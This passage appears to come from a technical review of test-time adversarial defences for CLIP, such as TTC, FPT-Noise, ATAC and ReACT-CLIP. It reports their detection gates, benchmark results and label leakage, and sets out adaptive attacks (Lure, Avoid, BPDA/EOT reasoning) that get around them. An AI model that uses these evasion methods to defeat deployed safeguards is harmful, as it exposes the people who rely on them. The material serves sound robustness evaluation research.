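Papers agree less about stronger attacks at the same budget. Nie and colleagues report that TTC "collapses" at 4/255 under APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD in AutoAttack. *ReACT-CLIP* reports 23.56% for TTC under AutoAttack at that budget on nine datasets, about the same as under ordinary PGD. Neither test involved an attacker who knew about TTC. Xing and colleagues only sketched an adaptive attack, and *ATAC* (2025) later found that TTC lost most of its robustness under such attacks.

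### Where to put the threshold

Xing and colleagues chose 0.2 by looking at clean images only, so the threshold isn't fitted to any particular attack. They then varied it, keeping two steps and an attack budget of 1/255:

| Threshold | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.56% | 61.63% |
| 0.10 | 18.14% | 61.46% |
| 0.15 | 31.84% | 61.00% |
| 0.20 | 39.17% | 59.75% |
| 0.25 | 42.62% | 57.31% |
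| 0.30 | 43.89% | 54.18% |
| 0.35 | 44.35% | 50.67% |
| 0.40 | 44.52% | 47.75% |

At a threshold of 0.05, almost every image passes the gate and TTC does little more than add noise. At 0.4, it counterattacks most images, including clean ones. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.2 increases robust accuracy by seven points and lowers clean accuracy by about one, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy by less than one point and lowers clean accuracy by more than six.

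A perfect gate would counterattack every attacked image and no clean one, giving about 44.5% robust accuracy and 61.6% clean accuracy. With a threshold of 0.2, TTC falls short by about five points on robust accuracy and two on clean accuracy, which is respectable for a single measurement with a single threshold.

The same threshold was too low for CIFAR-10 and arguably too high for ImageNet, so the gate made opposite errors that the averages hide. On CIFAR-10, TTC's clean accuracy was 81.18%, the same as with noise alone, so the gate must have passed practically every clean image. But it also passed many attacked ones, since raising the threshold to 0.4 increased robust accuracy from 28.75% to 52.36%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was ten points lower than with noise alone because the gate sent many clean images to the counterattack. Raising the threshold to 0.4 increased robust accuracy there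 by only 2.5 points.

### Strong noise reverses the order

*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) measures how drift changes as the noise gets stronger. It mainly uses a larger CLIP model, trained on a different collection of images, and averages the results over eight datasets of specialised subjects such as flowers, aircraft and textures. Under weak noise, attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones, as in TTC. As the noise grew, this reversed, and attacked images drifted much further than clean ones.

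The same crossing appeared with uniform and Gaussian noise, with attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and with OpenAI's original version of the larger model. Strong changes to an image's colours or geometry also moved the representations of attacked images further than those of clean ones.

Malik and colleagues explain this geometrically. They think of clean images as occupying a broad region of CLIP's representation space, where moderate noise moves an image without changing its meaning. An attack pushes the image out of that region into a small pocket. Weak noise hardly moves the image because it stays in the pocket, but strong noise pushes it out and moves it a long way.

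Their measurements are consistent with this. As they added more noise to attacked images, the embeddings moved closer to those of clean images with the same noise, and many of the images regained their correct labels. Adding noise of 48/255 to every image raised robust accuracy from 0.01% to 60.5% against attacks at 4/255, but lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. Xing and colleagues had found noise almost useless because they tried only 4/255. The 2015 study had already suggested that the noise must be much stronger than the attack.

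The new gate adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 and measures how far the embedding moves. If it moves by more than 0.85, the gate turns on a defence such as TTC's counterattack. Otherwise, CLIP classifies the image without the noise. The 0.85 threshold isn't comparable with TTC's 0.2, because the noise is stronger, the model is different and the formula doesn't divide by the embedding's length.

Malik and colleagues kept the counterattack, with five steps, and changed only the gate. They attacked the images with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255:

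| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| Counterattack on every image | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| Counterattack when drift is low under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| Counterattack when drift is high under strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% |

The second row shows how much a counterattack damages a clean image, and therefore how much the gate matters. TTC's gate wrongly flagged more than 25% of the clean images, while the new gate flagged fewer than 10%. The new gate recovered 11.5 points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robust accuracy. On ImageNet and four variants of it, the average of clean and robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 66.2%.

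Unlike Xing and colleagues, Malik and colleagues used attacked images to choose their threshold. They tried many settings on the eight datasets and kept the one with the best average of clean and robust accuracy. The 0.85 threshold is therefore fitted to images from a standard attack on static CLIP. They tuned TTC's gate on the same datasets, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

The strong-noise signal also turned out to be less tidy on a smaller model. Two months later the same three researchers, with two others, reported in *ReACT-CLIP* that neither weak-noise nor strong-noise drift alone reliably ranked images from clean to heavily attacked. The relative increase from one to the other worked better:

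*r* = (*d*_high − *d*_low) / *d*_low,

where *d*_low and *d*_high are the drifts under weaker and stronger noise. Even so, a gate that used only *r* passed just 74.22% of clean images and caught 85.15% of those attacked at 1/255. They raised these figures to 95.44% and 93.24% by also checking how much CLIP's class probabilities changed when they slightly distorted the image.

### Is the signal a property of adversarial images?

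Malik and colleagues repeated their measurements on two adversarially trained CLIP models, FARE and DeltaCLIP. Clean and attacked images drifted by similar amounts at every noise strength, so the gate could no longer reliably separate them. Strong noise also no longer restored the right labels. They take this as support for their geometric picture, because adversarial training teaches the model to give clean and attacked images similar representations, which should remove the pockets.

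Xing and colleagues found that adversarial finetuning made CLIP's encoder orders of magnitude less sensitive to noise, so when they added TTC to finetuned models, they had to keep the original CLIP encoder just to compute the drift. Robust accuracy rose from 20.00% to 33.85% on FARE, but by only two or three points on two models with supervised finetuning.

FARE is the more informative case because attacks still work on it. In tests by Malik and colleagues, its robust accuracy was only 25.86%, so it misclassified about three-quarters of the attacked images. Yet noise doesn't move their representations in any unusual way. An image can therefore be adversarial without showing unusual drift, at least on a model like FARE. Unusual drift seems to come from the combination of a fragile model and the usual methods of attacking it.

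There is some evidence that a detector's success can depend heavily on which attack the tester chooses. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi et al., 2026) used CLIP to detect attacks on other classifiers, without adding noise. Its simplest detector measured how close an image's embedding was to where those of attacked images tend to fall. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 94 against a one-step gradient attack and 89 against PGD, but only 66 and 67 against two attacks that look for the smallest change that works. This detector doesn't measure drift, so its scores don't carry over to TTC.

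On ordinary CLIP, the signal may be hard to avoid, whatever the attack. Malik and colleagues saw the reversal even with an attack that ignores the labels and only tries to change the image's features. Their improved version of TTC also did almost as well against three other attacks as against PGD. One of the three used EOT, but they describe their attacks as running on CLIP without the defence, so it would not have accounted for the gate.

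Nie and colleagues make a better argument for this view, using a different signal. They blurred away the fine detail of each image and found that attacked embeddings changed abruptly while clean ones changed gradually. When they confined the attack to coarse patterns, which blurring doesn't remove, it needed a budget of 16/255 to do the damage that fine patterns did at 2/255. The larger changes left visible wavy marks. If drift under noise behaves the same way, an attacker might be able to avoid the signal only by making the attack visible.

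But an attacker doesn't have to remove the signal altogether. An image passes both drift gates if its representation moves enough under weak noise and not too much under strong noise, as it does for most clean photographs. It is still unknown whether CLIP mislabels any images that are within 4/255 of an ordinary photograph and also move like one under noise. The attacks in these tests can't answer this, because they were designed to raise CLIP's loss or change its features, without regard to how the resulting images would behave under noise.

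## FPT-Noise: a threshold on two noise levels and an image-specific noise schedule

Deng and colleagues published FPT-Noise in October 2025, eight months before Malik and colleagues described how strong noise reverses TTC's signal. FPT-Noise already used that pattern. It measures how far an image's embedding moves under weak noise and under strong noise, and acts on the difference. Deng and colleagues criticized TTC because the user has to choose the number of counterattack steps to suit an attack of unknown strength, and because it uses the same strength of noise on every image, whether the image shows a single handwritten digit or a cluttered street.

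### One measurement from two noise levels

Let *f*(*x*) be CLIP's embedding of an image *x*, *n*₄ random noise of up to 4/255, and *n*₃₂ random noise of up to 32/255. The measurement, called *m* here, is

*m* = ( ‖*f*(*x* + *n*₃₂) − *f*(*x*)‖ − ‖*f*(*x* + *n*₄) − *f*(*x*)‖ ) / ‖*f*(*x*)‖.

In an invented example, an embedding has length 10, weak noise moves it by 1, and strong noise moves it by 6, so *m* is (6 − 1) / 10 = 0.50. FPT-Noise treats an image as attacked if *m* is above 0.32. False stability under weak noise and its reversal under strong noise both raise *m* for an attacked image.

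The denominator adds a third effect. Deng and colleagues found that attacks shorten the embedding, and that stronger attacks shorten it more. If the embedding in the example had length 8, the same two movements would give an *m* of 0.63. But CLIP compares only the directions of vectors when it classifies an image, so the shortening is a side effect of the usual attacks and isn't needed to produce a wrong label.

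The paper compares the average *m* of clean and attacked images on 16 datasets as evidence that *m* separates them, but averages don't show how much the two groups overlap. The drift-only gate that Malik and colleagues tested in *ReACT-CLIP* used a close relative of *m*. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of clean images and missed about 15% of those attacked at 1/255, but almost none of those attacked at 4/255. Weak attacks are therefore harder for this kind of gate to detect, and FPT-Noise's main tests use a budget of 1/255. FPT-Noise reports accuracy but no detection rates, so the error rate of its own gate is unknown.

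### From the measurement to the counterattack

After measuring *m*, FPT-Noise processes an image as follows:

1. A small neural network, the attention module, reads the image's embedding and sets a noise strength *σ*.
2. The defence draws Gaussian noise and multiplies it by *σ* and by *k* = exp(*m* − 0.32). If *k* comes out below 1 or above 6, the defence uses 1 or 6 instead.
3. Starting from this noise, it runs two steps of TTC's counterattack to get a change *δ*.
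4. If *m* is above 0.32, it adds the whole of *δ* to the image.
5. If *m* is 0.32 or less, it checks how *δ* affects the embedding's length. If ‖*f*(*x* + *δ*)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*)‖ is above 1.125, it still adds the whole of *δ*.
6. Otherwise, it multiplies *δ* by a suppression weight, *W* = exp(10 · (*m* − 0.32)), and adds the result.
7. It applies TTE to the new image, combining CLIP's predictions for flipped and cropped copies.

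The length test in step 5 can catch attacked images that the threshold missed. Deng and colleagues observed on three datasets that a counterattack restores the length of an attacked image's embedding but hardly changes the length of a clean image's. An increase of more than 12.5% therefore suggests an attack.

The attention module makes the noise schedule specific to each image, and it is the least well explained part of the defence. It consists of a self-attention layer, which mixes several input vectors according to how well they match, and a normalisation step, which rescales the result. The self-attention layer contains thousands of adjustable weights, but Deng and colleagues don't explain where these come from. They describe the module as "pre-training-free", which suggests that they didn't train it. If they left the weights at random starting values, it is hard to see how the module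 could detect that a complex photograph needs more noise than a digit.

The use of self-attention is also puzzling, because CLIP embeds an image as a single vector. A self-attention layer that receives only this vector has nothing to mix, so it reduces to a fixed linear transformation. If the normalisation comes last and has its usual starting settings, it gives every output vector the same overall size. An untrained module of this kind would change the pattern of the noise from one image to the next but not its overall strength.

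The multiplier *k* varies less than its range suggests. It can reach 6 only if *m* reaches 2.11, which means strong noise would have to move the embedding by more than twice its own length. Two vectors of equal length are never that far apart, even when they point in opposite directions. An *m* of 1.0 is already very high and gives a *k* of about 2.

TTC limits its counterattack to 4/255 per pixel value, but the formula for FPT-Noise's counterattack has no limit. The main text also doesn't give the step size or say how many transformed copies the last step uses. Anyone rebuilding the defence would have to choose these settings, and the results could depend on them.

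Fitting the noise to the image may still be a good idea. Malik and colleagues did it in *ReACT-CLIP* with a formula that readers can check. Their defence averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies of an image, then moves the original embedding towards and past that average. The standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, is 0.03 + 0.042*r*, where *r* is their version of the two-noise measurement. An *r* of 1 gives noise of about 18/255, and an *r* of 3 gives about 40/255. With a fixed noise strength, robust accuracy fell from 47.42% at an attack budget of 1/255 to 10.64% at 16/255. With the formula, it rose from 53.82% to 60.50% over the same budgets. The schedule may not account for all of the gain, because the fixed version moved each embedding 1.2 times the distance to the average, and the new defence moves it 2 times the distance.

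### What the gate controls

Suppose an attacked photograph has an *m* of 0.50. Then *k* is exp(0.18), or about 1.20, so the starting noise is 20% stronger than the level set by the attention module, and the image gets the full counterattack. A clean photograph might have an *m* of 0.22. The formula then gives 0.90, so *k* is raised to its lower limit of 1. If the counterattack lengthens the embedding by only 3%, the image also fails the length test, and the defence adds only exp(−1), or about 37%, of the counterattack, a fraction called the suppression weight.

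The table shows how the treatment changes with *m* when the length ratio stays at or below 1.125.

| Measurement *m* | Multiplier *k* | Share of the counterattack added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.12 | 1 | 14% |
| 0.22 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.31 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 100% |
| 1.00 | 1.97 | 100% |

The gate controls how much of the counterattack an image receives, and it changes gradually around the threshold of 0.32, so an image at 0.31 still receives 90%. An attacked image has to fall well below the threshold to avoid most of the counterattack, and even then CLIP's predictions for the flipped and cropped copies might correct the label.

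The drawback of this caution is that every clean image gets at least a little of the counterattack. The defence also has to compute the counterattack for every image before deciding how much of it to keep, whereas TTC skips it for images that pass the gate. Deng and colleagues measured 44 milliseconds per image for FPT-Noise and 26 for TTC.

### Results against an attacker who doesn't know

The attackers in these tests were "unaware of any Test-Time defense operations". In their survey of earlier work, Deng and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the main kinds of attack, but they didn't run one. They used ten-step PGD and standard AutoAttack, both at 1/255. The table gives averages over the same 16 datasets that Xing and colleagues used. AOM is an earlier defence that, like *ReACT-CLIP*, moves embeddings towards an average of noisy copies, but with a fixed noise strength and no gate.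 TeCoA and PMG-AFT, like FARE, are adversarially finetuned CLIP models.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.07% |
| TeCoA | 40.42% | 26.38% | 23.34% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.15% | 28.61% | 26.55% |
| FARE | 49.55% | 29.07% | 28.60% |
| Anti-adversary | 51.52% | 24.09% | 30.77% |
| AOM | 58.27% | 27.11% | 32.31% |
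| TTC | 59.75% | 39.17% | 6.89% |
| FPT-Noise | 60.39% | 55.11% | 56.86% |

The clean figures come from the PGD test. In the AutoAttack test, FPT-Noise had a clean accuracy of 60.52%, against 61.29% for undefended CLIP. It lowered clean accuracy by about one point and kept more than nine-tenths of the remaining accuracy under attack. On Food101, a set of photographs of dishes, it raised accuracy under PGD from 0.70% to 73.18%. Relative to its clean accuracy, it did worst on the satellite images of EuroSAT, where PGD reduced accuracy from 38.02% to 25.28%.

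FPT-Noise used two counterattack steps at every attack budget from 1/255 to 8/255, so it avoided the manual adjustment for which TTC was criticized. It worked even better on a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, with 67.96% under PGD and 68.52% under AutoAttack. When Deng and colleagues added it to the three finetuned models, robust accuracy rose by only three to six points. They attribute the small gain to the finetuned models' reduced sensitivity.

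The table above omits one baseline, Hedge Defense, because its AutoAttack figures are unusable. They are identical to those for undefended CLIP on all 16 datasets, for both clean and attacked images, as if the defence had been off.

### Which parts do the work

Deng and colleagues also changed one part of the defence at a time:

| Version | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 55.11% | 56.86% |
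| No length test or suppression weight | 53.37% | 49.68% |
| TTC's threshold instead of the two-noise one | 46.72% | 10.38% |
| Random noise instead of the attention module's | 20.40% | 28.77% |

Replacing the two-noise-level threshold with TTC's lowered accuracy by 46 points under AutoAttack but by only eight under PGD. The resulting AutoAttack accuracy is close to the 6.89% that TTC itself scored in the same tests. Papers also disagree about how badly AutoAttack hurts TTC at this smaller budget. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik and colleagues measured 32.44% for TTC under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over nine datasets. On the same datasets, TTC's results in the FPT-Noise paper average 6.3%. Both tests used the same CLIP model and budget, so the fivefold difference suggests a fault in someone's implementation or settings. Until someone resolves it, the PGD result is the safer estimate of what the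 new threshold adds.

The last row is harder to interpret. When random noise replaced the attention module's noise, robust accuracy under PGD fell to 20.40%. Yet Xing and colleagues had measured 33.28% for TTE alone, with no noise or counterattack, and FPT-Noise ends with the same kind of averaging. The random noise wasn't strong enough to explain the loss, since clean accuracy was 61.14%, almost as high as without a defence. Perhaps the averaging was switched off in this test, or the random noise replaced the whole counterattack and not just its starting point, as the description fits both explanations.

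Every version includes the averaging over transformed copies. Deng and colleagues write that TTE alone gives limited gains but report no figures for it. If the 33.28% carried over to their setup, more than half of FPT-Noise's robust accuracy under PGD could come from flipping and cropping rather than from the threshold or the noise schedule.

### Why the stronger attack did slightly worse

AutoAttack lowered undefended CLIP's accuracy more than PGD did, but with FPT-Noise, accuracy was 1.75 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. Carlini and colleagues list a stronger attack doing less damage as one of their warning signs.

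Deng and colleagues attribute the result to the length test. AutoAttack changes the length of the embedding more than PGD does, so the defence detects it more easily. Their ablation supports this explanation. Without the length test and the suppression weight, AutoAttack did more damage than PGD, as one would expect. But the length test can't be the whole explanation, because Anti-adversary and AOM don't have one and their accuracy was also five to seven points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD.

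As with FPT-Noise, the attacker never took these two defences into account. The attacks ran on the static model, and AutoAttack is stronger in that it fools the static model more often. That advantage need not carry over when its images go through a defence that was not part of the attack. Its images may also be easier to return to the correct label, because AutoAttack stops once the label is barely wrong, whereas PGD keeps increasing the loss for all ten steps. By contrast, the three finetuned models have their defence in the weights, so the attacker could target the model actually in use, and AutoAttack did more damage than PGD to all three.

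The ordering varies with the model and the defence. Deng and colleagues found that AutoAttack did more damage than PGD when FPT-Noise defended two CLIP models with an older design, ResNet50 and ResNet101, by about five and two points respectively. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik and colleagues found that AutoAttack at 1/255 did less damage than 100-step PGD to three of seven test-time defences and more to the other four. An attack's strength against static CLIP is therefore a poor guide to its strength against a defended model.

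A larger attack budget can help the defender. In the same tests with 100-step PGD, Malik and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 58.99% for their own defence when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255, and 64.25% when the limit was 16/255. The gate caught almost every strongly attacked image but missed some of the weakly attacked ones, so an attacker who doesn't know about the gate makes the image easier to detect by attacking harder.

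In some of the FPT-Noise results, the defended model did better on attacked images than on clean ones. On ResNet50, its average accuracy was 57.36% under PGD and 55.20% on clean images. The same happened with the standard model on SUN397, a set of scenes, under PGD, and on STL10 under AutoAttack. This is possible because the attacker uses the true label to decide which way to push the image. A defence that pushes the image back and overshoots moves it towards the true label. The attack therefore reveals information about that label, which an attacker who knew about the defence would have no reason to do. Malik and colleagues saw a much larger effect with a strong setting of AOM, which classified 73.9% of attacked images correctly but only 55.2% of clean ones.

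### What an informed attacker could compute

The published description of FPT-Noise is nearly complete, so we can consider what a reader could work out about each part. A part that the attacker can compute provides no secrecy. In the table, "approximate" means using BPDA and "average over" means using EOT.

| Component | What an informed attacker can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's embedding and its length | compute | the weights are public |
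| Noise at 4/255 and 32/255 | average over | the defence draws it afresh, but the strengths are known |
| Measurement *m* | average over | it depends on both draws of noise |
| Threshold of 0.32 | compute | it is a published constant |
| Attention module's *σ* | compute with the weights; otherwise approximate or average over | the origin of the weights is unclear |
| Multiplier *k* | compute from *m* | the formula and limits are published |
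| Gaussian starting noise | average over | the defence draws it afresh |
| Counterattack | compute for a given draw; approximate its gradient | it is two gradient steps on a public model |
| Length test at 1.125 | compute for a given draw; approximate the switch | it is a published constant, but the outcome jumps |
| Suppression weight *W* | compute from *m* | the formula is published |
| Flipped and cropped copies | compute if the crops are fixed; average over if they are random | the number and choice of crops are unclear |

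The attention module is the only entry that might hide anything from the attacker besides fresh random numbers. If its weights came with released code, the attacker would have them. If the defence drew new random weights for every image, the attacker could average over those too. The attack would be harder if the defender drew random weights once and kept them secret. The attacker could still build similar modules and look for an image that gets past all of them, much as Carlini and Wagner's attacker in 2017 trained a copy of a detector whose weights were hidden.

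The counterattack is the hardest part to handle exactly. It is computed by following gradients, so finding how it responds to a change in the image requires taking gradients of gradients, which is slow but possible. In their outline of an adaptive attack on TTC, Xing and colleagues proposed approximating the whole counterattack with a single step.

FPT-Noise is, in one respect, easier for an informed attacker to deal with than TTC. TTC's gate turns the counterattack on or off, which gives the attacker no useful gradient. In FPT-Noise, both *k* and the suppression weight equal 1 when *m* is exactly 0.32, so the treatment changes smoothly as an image crosses the threshold, except where the length test makes it jump. The smooth gate is sensible for clean images near the threshold, but it also means that gradient masking could account for less of the defence's measured strength.

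The random draws slow the attack. Suppose that finding a gradient takes three times as long as the 44 milliseconds FPT-Noise needs to classify an image, and that the attacker averages over 100 draws at each of 100 steps. The attack would then take about 22 minutes per image on one graphics card of the kind Deng and colleagues used, or less if the card processed several draws at once. Testing all 16 datasets this way would be a burden for a laboratory, but the delay would be manageable for an attacker who needs only one picture misclassified.

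## What happened when CLIP defences met informed attackers

TTC and ATAC, a later test-time defence for CLIP, each lost more than nine-tenths of their robustness when tested against informed attackers instead of uninformed ones. A paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 reports that basic adaptive attacks also defeat six recent CLIP defences. Most designers of such defences still test them only with images made to fool undefended CLIP.

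### The attack that TTC's designers wrote down

Xing and colleagues acknowledged among TTC's limitations that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defences, and cited the 2022 study by Croce and colleagues. In an appendix, they also wrote down what an informed attacker would try to do. TTC computes a counterattack *δ*\*(*x*) for an image *x* and has CLIP classify the sum. The attacker therefore looks for an image *x*′, within the attack budget *ε* of the original *x*, that solves

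maximise *L*( *f*(*x*′ + *δ*\*(*x*′)), *y* ), with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where *L* is the loss for the true label *y*. This is harder than an ordinary attack because the counterattack is itself the result of an optimisation, and it changes whenever the attacker changes the image. Xing and colleagues suggested replacing it with a single step:

*δ*\*(*x*′) ≈ *δ*₀ + *η* · ∇_δ ‖*f*(*x*′ + *δ*₀) − *f*(*x*′)‖,

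where *δ*₀ is random starting noise and *η* is the step size. The attacker can then run PGD on the whole expression. They wrote that this "may break the counterattacks", but they reported no results.

The formula leaves out TTC's gate, as if TTC counterattacked every image. With the gate in place, an informed attacker can either pass the gate, so that TTC never counterattacks, or trigger the counterattack and make sure that CLIP still gives the wrong label afterwards.

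### Lure and Avoid

ATAC's designers tried both plans in November 2025, against TTC and their own defence. They called the first Avoid and the second Lure.

ATAC flips and rotates the image instead of adding noise, and records how each change shifts CLIP's embedding. The shifts point in scattered directions for a clean image, but in nearly the same direction for an image attacked with PGD. ATAC measures this agreement as the average cosine similarity between each shift and the mean shift. If the average is above 0.85, ATAC moves the embedding a long way in the shared direction and classifies the result.

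To get a usable gradient, the attackers replaced each defence's on-off gate with a smooth curve. For TTC, the share of the counterattack applied became

*g* = 1 / (1 + exp(−40 · (0.2 − *τ*))),

where *τ* is the drift ratio averaged over 40 draws of noise. At a drift of 0.15 the formula gives 88% of the counterattack, at 0.20 it gives half, and at 0.25 it gives 12%. This is close enough to the real gate for the attack to work on both, and smooth enough to follow.

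Lure then maximised the counterattacked image's loss minus *τ*, which kept the drift low while making the final answer wrong. Avoid maximised plain CLIP's loss plus *τ*, which raised the drift and helped the image past the gate. The versions for ATAC did the same with its agreement score. All the attacks took ten steps at a budget of 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | TTC: PGD | TTC: Lure | TTC: Avoid | ATAC: PGD | ATAC: Lure | ATAC: Avoid |
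|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.06 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 86.27 | 5.83 | 11.25 |
| Caltech256 | 27.25 | 4.58 | 8.75 | 90.86 | 15.83 | 47.50 |
| OxfordPets | 24.64 | 0.00 | 1.67 | 87.46 | 10.83 | 45.83 |
| StanfordCars | 12.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 70.80 | 4.17 | 18.33 |
| EuroSAT | 13.57 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 66.57 | 6.25 | 9.17 |
| DTD | 11.40 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 76.06 | 3.33 | 15.42 |
| Average | 16.46 | 1.11 | 2.43 | 79.67 | 7.71 | 24.58 |

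The last row is the plain average of the six above it. The published averages differ from it by up to three points.

Under Lure, TTC was hardly better than no defence, since PGD at this budget leaves static CLIP with almost no correct answers on these datasets. ATAC kept 7.71% accuracy, which its designers call "nontrivial robustness". They also count it as an advantage that ATAC took longer to attack, at about 0.65 seconds per image against 0.15 for TTC, but an extra half second is hardly a deterrent.

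ATAC's 7.71% is also an upper bound. The designers ran the attack for ten steps, and Carlini and colleagues advise adding steps until the attack stops improving. Counting an image as safe only if it survived both Lure and Avoid could also have lowered the figure. All the scores for Lure and Avoid are multiples of 1/240, so these tests probably used 240 images per dataset. If so, the uncertainty in ATAC's average is only about 1.5 points either way.

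The result for TTC needs more caution because it is unclear which settings the tested defence used. Its PGD scores in the table are identical to those Xing and colleagues published for TTC with noise and counterattacks of up to 4/255, but the settings listed for the adaptive attack limit both to 2/255. If the lower limits apply only to the attacker's model of TTC, the attack succeeded with a rough copy of the defence, which makes it more impressive. If they apply to the defence under test, some of the drop came from weakening TTC.

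ATAC was also tested against an extended version of AutoAttack, with six component attacks, at the same budget of 4/255. It scored 57.49% on CIFAR-100 and 40.00% on DTD, a texture dataset. Ten steps of Lure reduced these scores to 5.83% and 3.33%. AutoAttack is much more thorough than Lure, but it was run against a model that didn't include ATAC.

Avoid did worse than Lure against ATAC, which is odd because an attacker would seem to gain by keeping the correction switched off. The designers argue that raising the loss of the true label pushes the embedding in one consistent direction, which ATAC is built to detect, so Avoid's two goals conflict. That may be true of Avoid but not of every attack. Avoid adds its two goals with equal weight, and Tramèr and colleagues beat a 2019 detector after a summed loss of this kind had failed.

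Lure has no such conflict, because it isn't designed to look like a clean image. ATAC's detector separated clean images from standard attacks almost perfectly, but this didn't protect against an attacker who wanted to be detected.

### Attacks that reveal the right label

Against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, ATAC classified 91.80% of attacked images correctly but only about 80% of clean ones, so the attack had apparently made the images easier to classify. CLIP with no defence classifies about 85% of the clean images correctly.

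The likely reason, as with some of the FPT-Noise results, is that the attacker used the true label. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.25 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.26 to "a photo of a wolf" (the numbers are invented), so CLIP gets it wrong. PGD pushes the embedding away from the dog phrase, and the similarity falls to 0.20. A defence that detects the direction of the push, and pushes back twice as far, raises the similarity to 0.30. The defended model now gives the right label for a photograph that CLIP got wrong before the attack, because the direction of the attacker's push depended on the true label.

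ATAC's designers tested this explanation by varying how much their attacks depended on the true label. The table gives average robust accuracy over six datasets, on which ATAC's clean accuracy was about 59%.

| Attack | CLIP alone | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| PGD at 4/255, stopped once the label changes | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| Attack that moves the embedding without using any label | 10.04% | 37.51% |
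| Attack towards a chosen wrong label | 0.21% | 35.44% |

The last row is the most informative, because that attack fools CLIP almost as reliably as PGD does. It pulls the image towards a wrong label instead of pushing it away from the right one, so reversing it reveals less. ATAC's accuracy fell by 46 points and was no longer higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The attacker knew nothing about ATAC in any of these tests. More than half of ATAC's apparent robustness to PGD depended on which of the equally available attacks the tester chose.

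The row for 127.5/255 shows how misleading the measurement can become. That budget lets an attacker turn every picture solid grey, so ATAC should have done no better than guessing. It scored 88.74% because PGD used the budget to push harder in the same revealing direction. ATAC's designers ran this test to demonstrate that effect. Carlini and colleagues list a larger budget that doesn't help the attacker as one of their warning signs, and this result is an extreme case.

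Leakage may also explain why ATAC scored lower under AutoAttack (60.23%) than under PGD (81.36%) on the same six datasets at 4/255. AutoAttack stops at the first wrong label, so its images contain less information about the right one, as do images from PGD runs that stopped early.

Other defences benefit in the same way. CSR, which Nie and colleagues built on their blurring test, moves a suspicious image towards its blurred version and away from its original embedding. Under PGD at 1/255, CSR's accuracy on aircraft was 31.2%, compared with 22.7% on the clean images. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, it was 22.9%, compared with 16.6%. Nie and colleagues suggest that attacked images encode information about the decision boundary and that CSR uses this information. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR scored about 60% against attacks that pushed images away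 from the true label's text, and between 45% and 50% against attacks that aimed at a wrong label or ignored labels.

In the same tests, TTC by contrast scored 2.7% when PGD pushed away from the true label and 25.4% when PGD aimed at a wrong one. TTC pushes the embedding away from its current position without first estimating which way the attack moved it, so it benefits less from the leak. Leakage inflates the scores of some defences much more than others, so a ranking based on standard PGD is unreliable.

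Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* that transforming attacked images in various ways shifts CLIP's representations of them along one dominant direction, whereas the representations of clean images scatter. They built a defence around this direction, which they named the "Defense Direction". ATAC relies on nearly the same observation. An attacker who knows this can choose an attack that gives the defence less information, as the attack towards a wrong label did with ATAC.

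In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik and colleagues guarded against leakage by attacking only the images that CLIP had classified correctly and leaving the rest unchanged. This prevents a defence from getting credit for a picture like the dog in the example. They point out that the original tests of two earlier defences, AOM and Defend-CLIP, did not correct for this.

The precaution removes only part of the leak, because an attack on a correctly classified image also reveals its label. In tests by Malik and colleagues, CLIP alone classified 85.05% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. AOM, which has no gate, classified 55.10% of the clean images correctly and 74.26% after an attack at 4/255. AOM's correction therefore made it misclassify many clean images that it would have classified correctly after an attack.

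### How designers tested the other defences

*ReACT-CLIP* openly makes the usual assumption that attackers have the public model but don't know what its user has added. Malik and colleagues describe this as the practical situation, and they made their attacks against CLIP before applying any defence. They followed the designers of TTC, DOC, MAC, AOM and Defend-CLIP, who had all used the same setting.

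| Defence | What it does | Attacks its designers ran |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | counterattacks images that drift little under weak noise | on CLIP alone; wrote down an informed attack |
| FPT-Noise | adjusts a counterattack to the rise in drift between two noise levels | on CLIP alone |
| ATAC | moves the embedding if flips and rotations shift it consistently | on CLIP alone, and two informed attacks |
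| CSR | pulls an image towards its blurred version if blurring changes it abruptly | on CLIP alone, with several goals |
| DOC | counterattacks in more varied directions | on CLIP alone |
| MAC | guides the counterattack with several views of the image | on CLIP alone |
| AOM | moves every embedding towards an average of noisy copies | on CLIP alone |
| Defend-CLIP | does the same when drift rises sharply with noise | on CLIP alone |
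| ReACT-CLIP | also fits the correction to each image | on CLIP alone |

In the subtitle of MAC's paper, *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), "adaptive counterattacks" means that the defence adapts to the image, not that an attacker has adapted to the defence.

Several of these papers strengthened their uninformed attacks. Malik and colleagues, for example, raised the PGD budget as far as 32/255, and their defence held up while its rivals collapsed. This is real evidence about attackers who don't know how strong an attack the defence expects, but much weaker evidence about an informed attacker, who could do far more with a budget of 32/255 than with one of 1/255.

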